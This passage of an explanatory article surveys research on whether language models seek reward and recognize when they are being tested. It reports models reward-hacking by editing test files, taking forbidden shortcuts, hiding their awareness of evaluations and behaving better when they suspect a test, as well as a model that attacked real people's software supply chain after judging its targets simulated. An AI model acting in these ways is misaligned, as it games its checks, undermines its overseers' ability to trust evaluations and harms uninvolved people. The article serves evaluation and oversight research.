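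The researchers attribute this to the model, because gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and learned to please users less thoroughly than the other versions learned their roles. That is plausible, but the method might also be biased toward the grader, for example because the documents about graders are more convincing. A constant bias would distort the gap for a single model but matter less for comparisons between checkpoints, since it would affect all of them.

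Two more models came from Redwood Research, which had trained them to exploit flaws in the grading, a behavior called reward hacking. They had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. A model can reward-hack without being reward-seeking, since it could learn one trick by habit without considering its grader. But a model that hacks in many ways is more likely to be reward-seeking, so the researchers expected larger gaps.

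For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 points in the unmodified model to 86 in the reward hacker. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood's researchers had likewise thought that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than that trick. This comparison supports the method less directly than the first one, because nobody knew in advance how reward-seeking the hackers were.

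Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If the method shows no gap in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have influenced its behavior. The rise during training was observed in a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, so it may not hold for other models or longer tasks.

Fine-tuning on the documents may also change more than the intended belief. A future model might notice that someone had planted the belief and hide its real preferences. The researchers scanned about 80,000 outputs for signs of this and found only one in which a model wondered whether the planted information was a red herring. But the scan could detect only doubts a model wrote down.

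### Recognizing a test

With planted beliefs, the prompt contains no stated conflict for a model to notice. Most alignment tests do contain recognizable signs that they are tests, and recent models often notice them. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict (Help Net Security, November 2026).

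The 96% doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test during real use. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, its suspicion would carry little information, and its behavior under suspicion would be a fair guide to its behavior in general. But the tests would reveal almost nothing about how it normally works if it suspected a test in only 1% of real tasks. Estimating this second rate requires data from deployment. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking any indirect measure of awareness, such as a probe or the model's written reasoning, also requires such data.

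A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and said so in 11% of interactions. A developer who counted only stated suspicions would have thought that awareness was falling.

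### Recognition and its effect on behavior

A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines a pass only if it changes what the model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. In these tasks, an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle partway through a long job and must decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well for the evaluators.

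Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. A correct description of what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate, while a wrong description lowered it. The models with the largest gaps between evaluation and real use also most often stated a wrong objective. For example, an agent that thinks the test measures persistence might push past a restriction it would normally respect.

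These results fit reward-seeking, because a model that seeks reward needs information about what the grader rewards as well as evidence that a grader exists. But they don't prove it, because an aligned model might also use a stated objective to work out what people want when the instructions are unclear.

Newer models may change their behaviour in response to less information about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

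The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author calls the findings very tentative. The added line also hints at the objective by mentioning that the benchmark measures behavior, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. Fable 5.2 exploited a weakness in the scoring of an ordinary programming benchmark, even though its cheating rate on the wider set of tasks was only about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model. Its rate on tasks designed as traps may therefore be low more because it recognizes the traps than because it has stopped cheating.

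Researchers can also directly change a model's awareness of being evaluated. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behavior became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar finding from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, where suppressing an internal representation of evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behavior. Some of the good behavior in those tests therefore seems to have depended on the model suspecting it was being tested. The interventions may have had other effects, so the size of the change is only a rough guide to how the model would behave in deployment.

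Another approach is to give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests that start from real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The test inputs are therefore much closer to ordinary use. This approach helps less with rare, dangerous opportunities, because few past conversations contain them.

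When a model suspects it is being tested, a failure is still stronger evidence than a pass. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that the setting is simulated.
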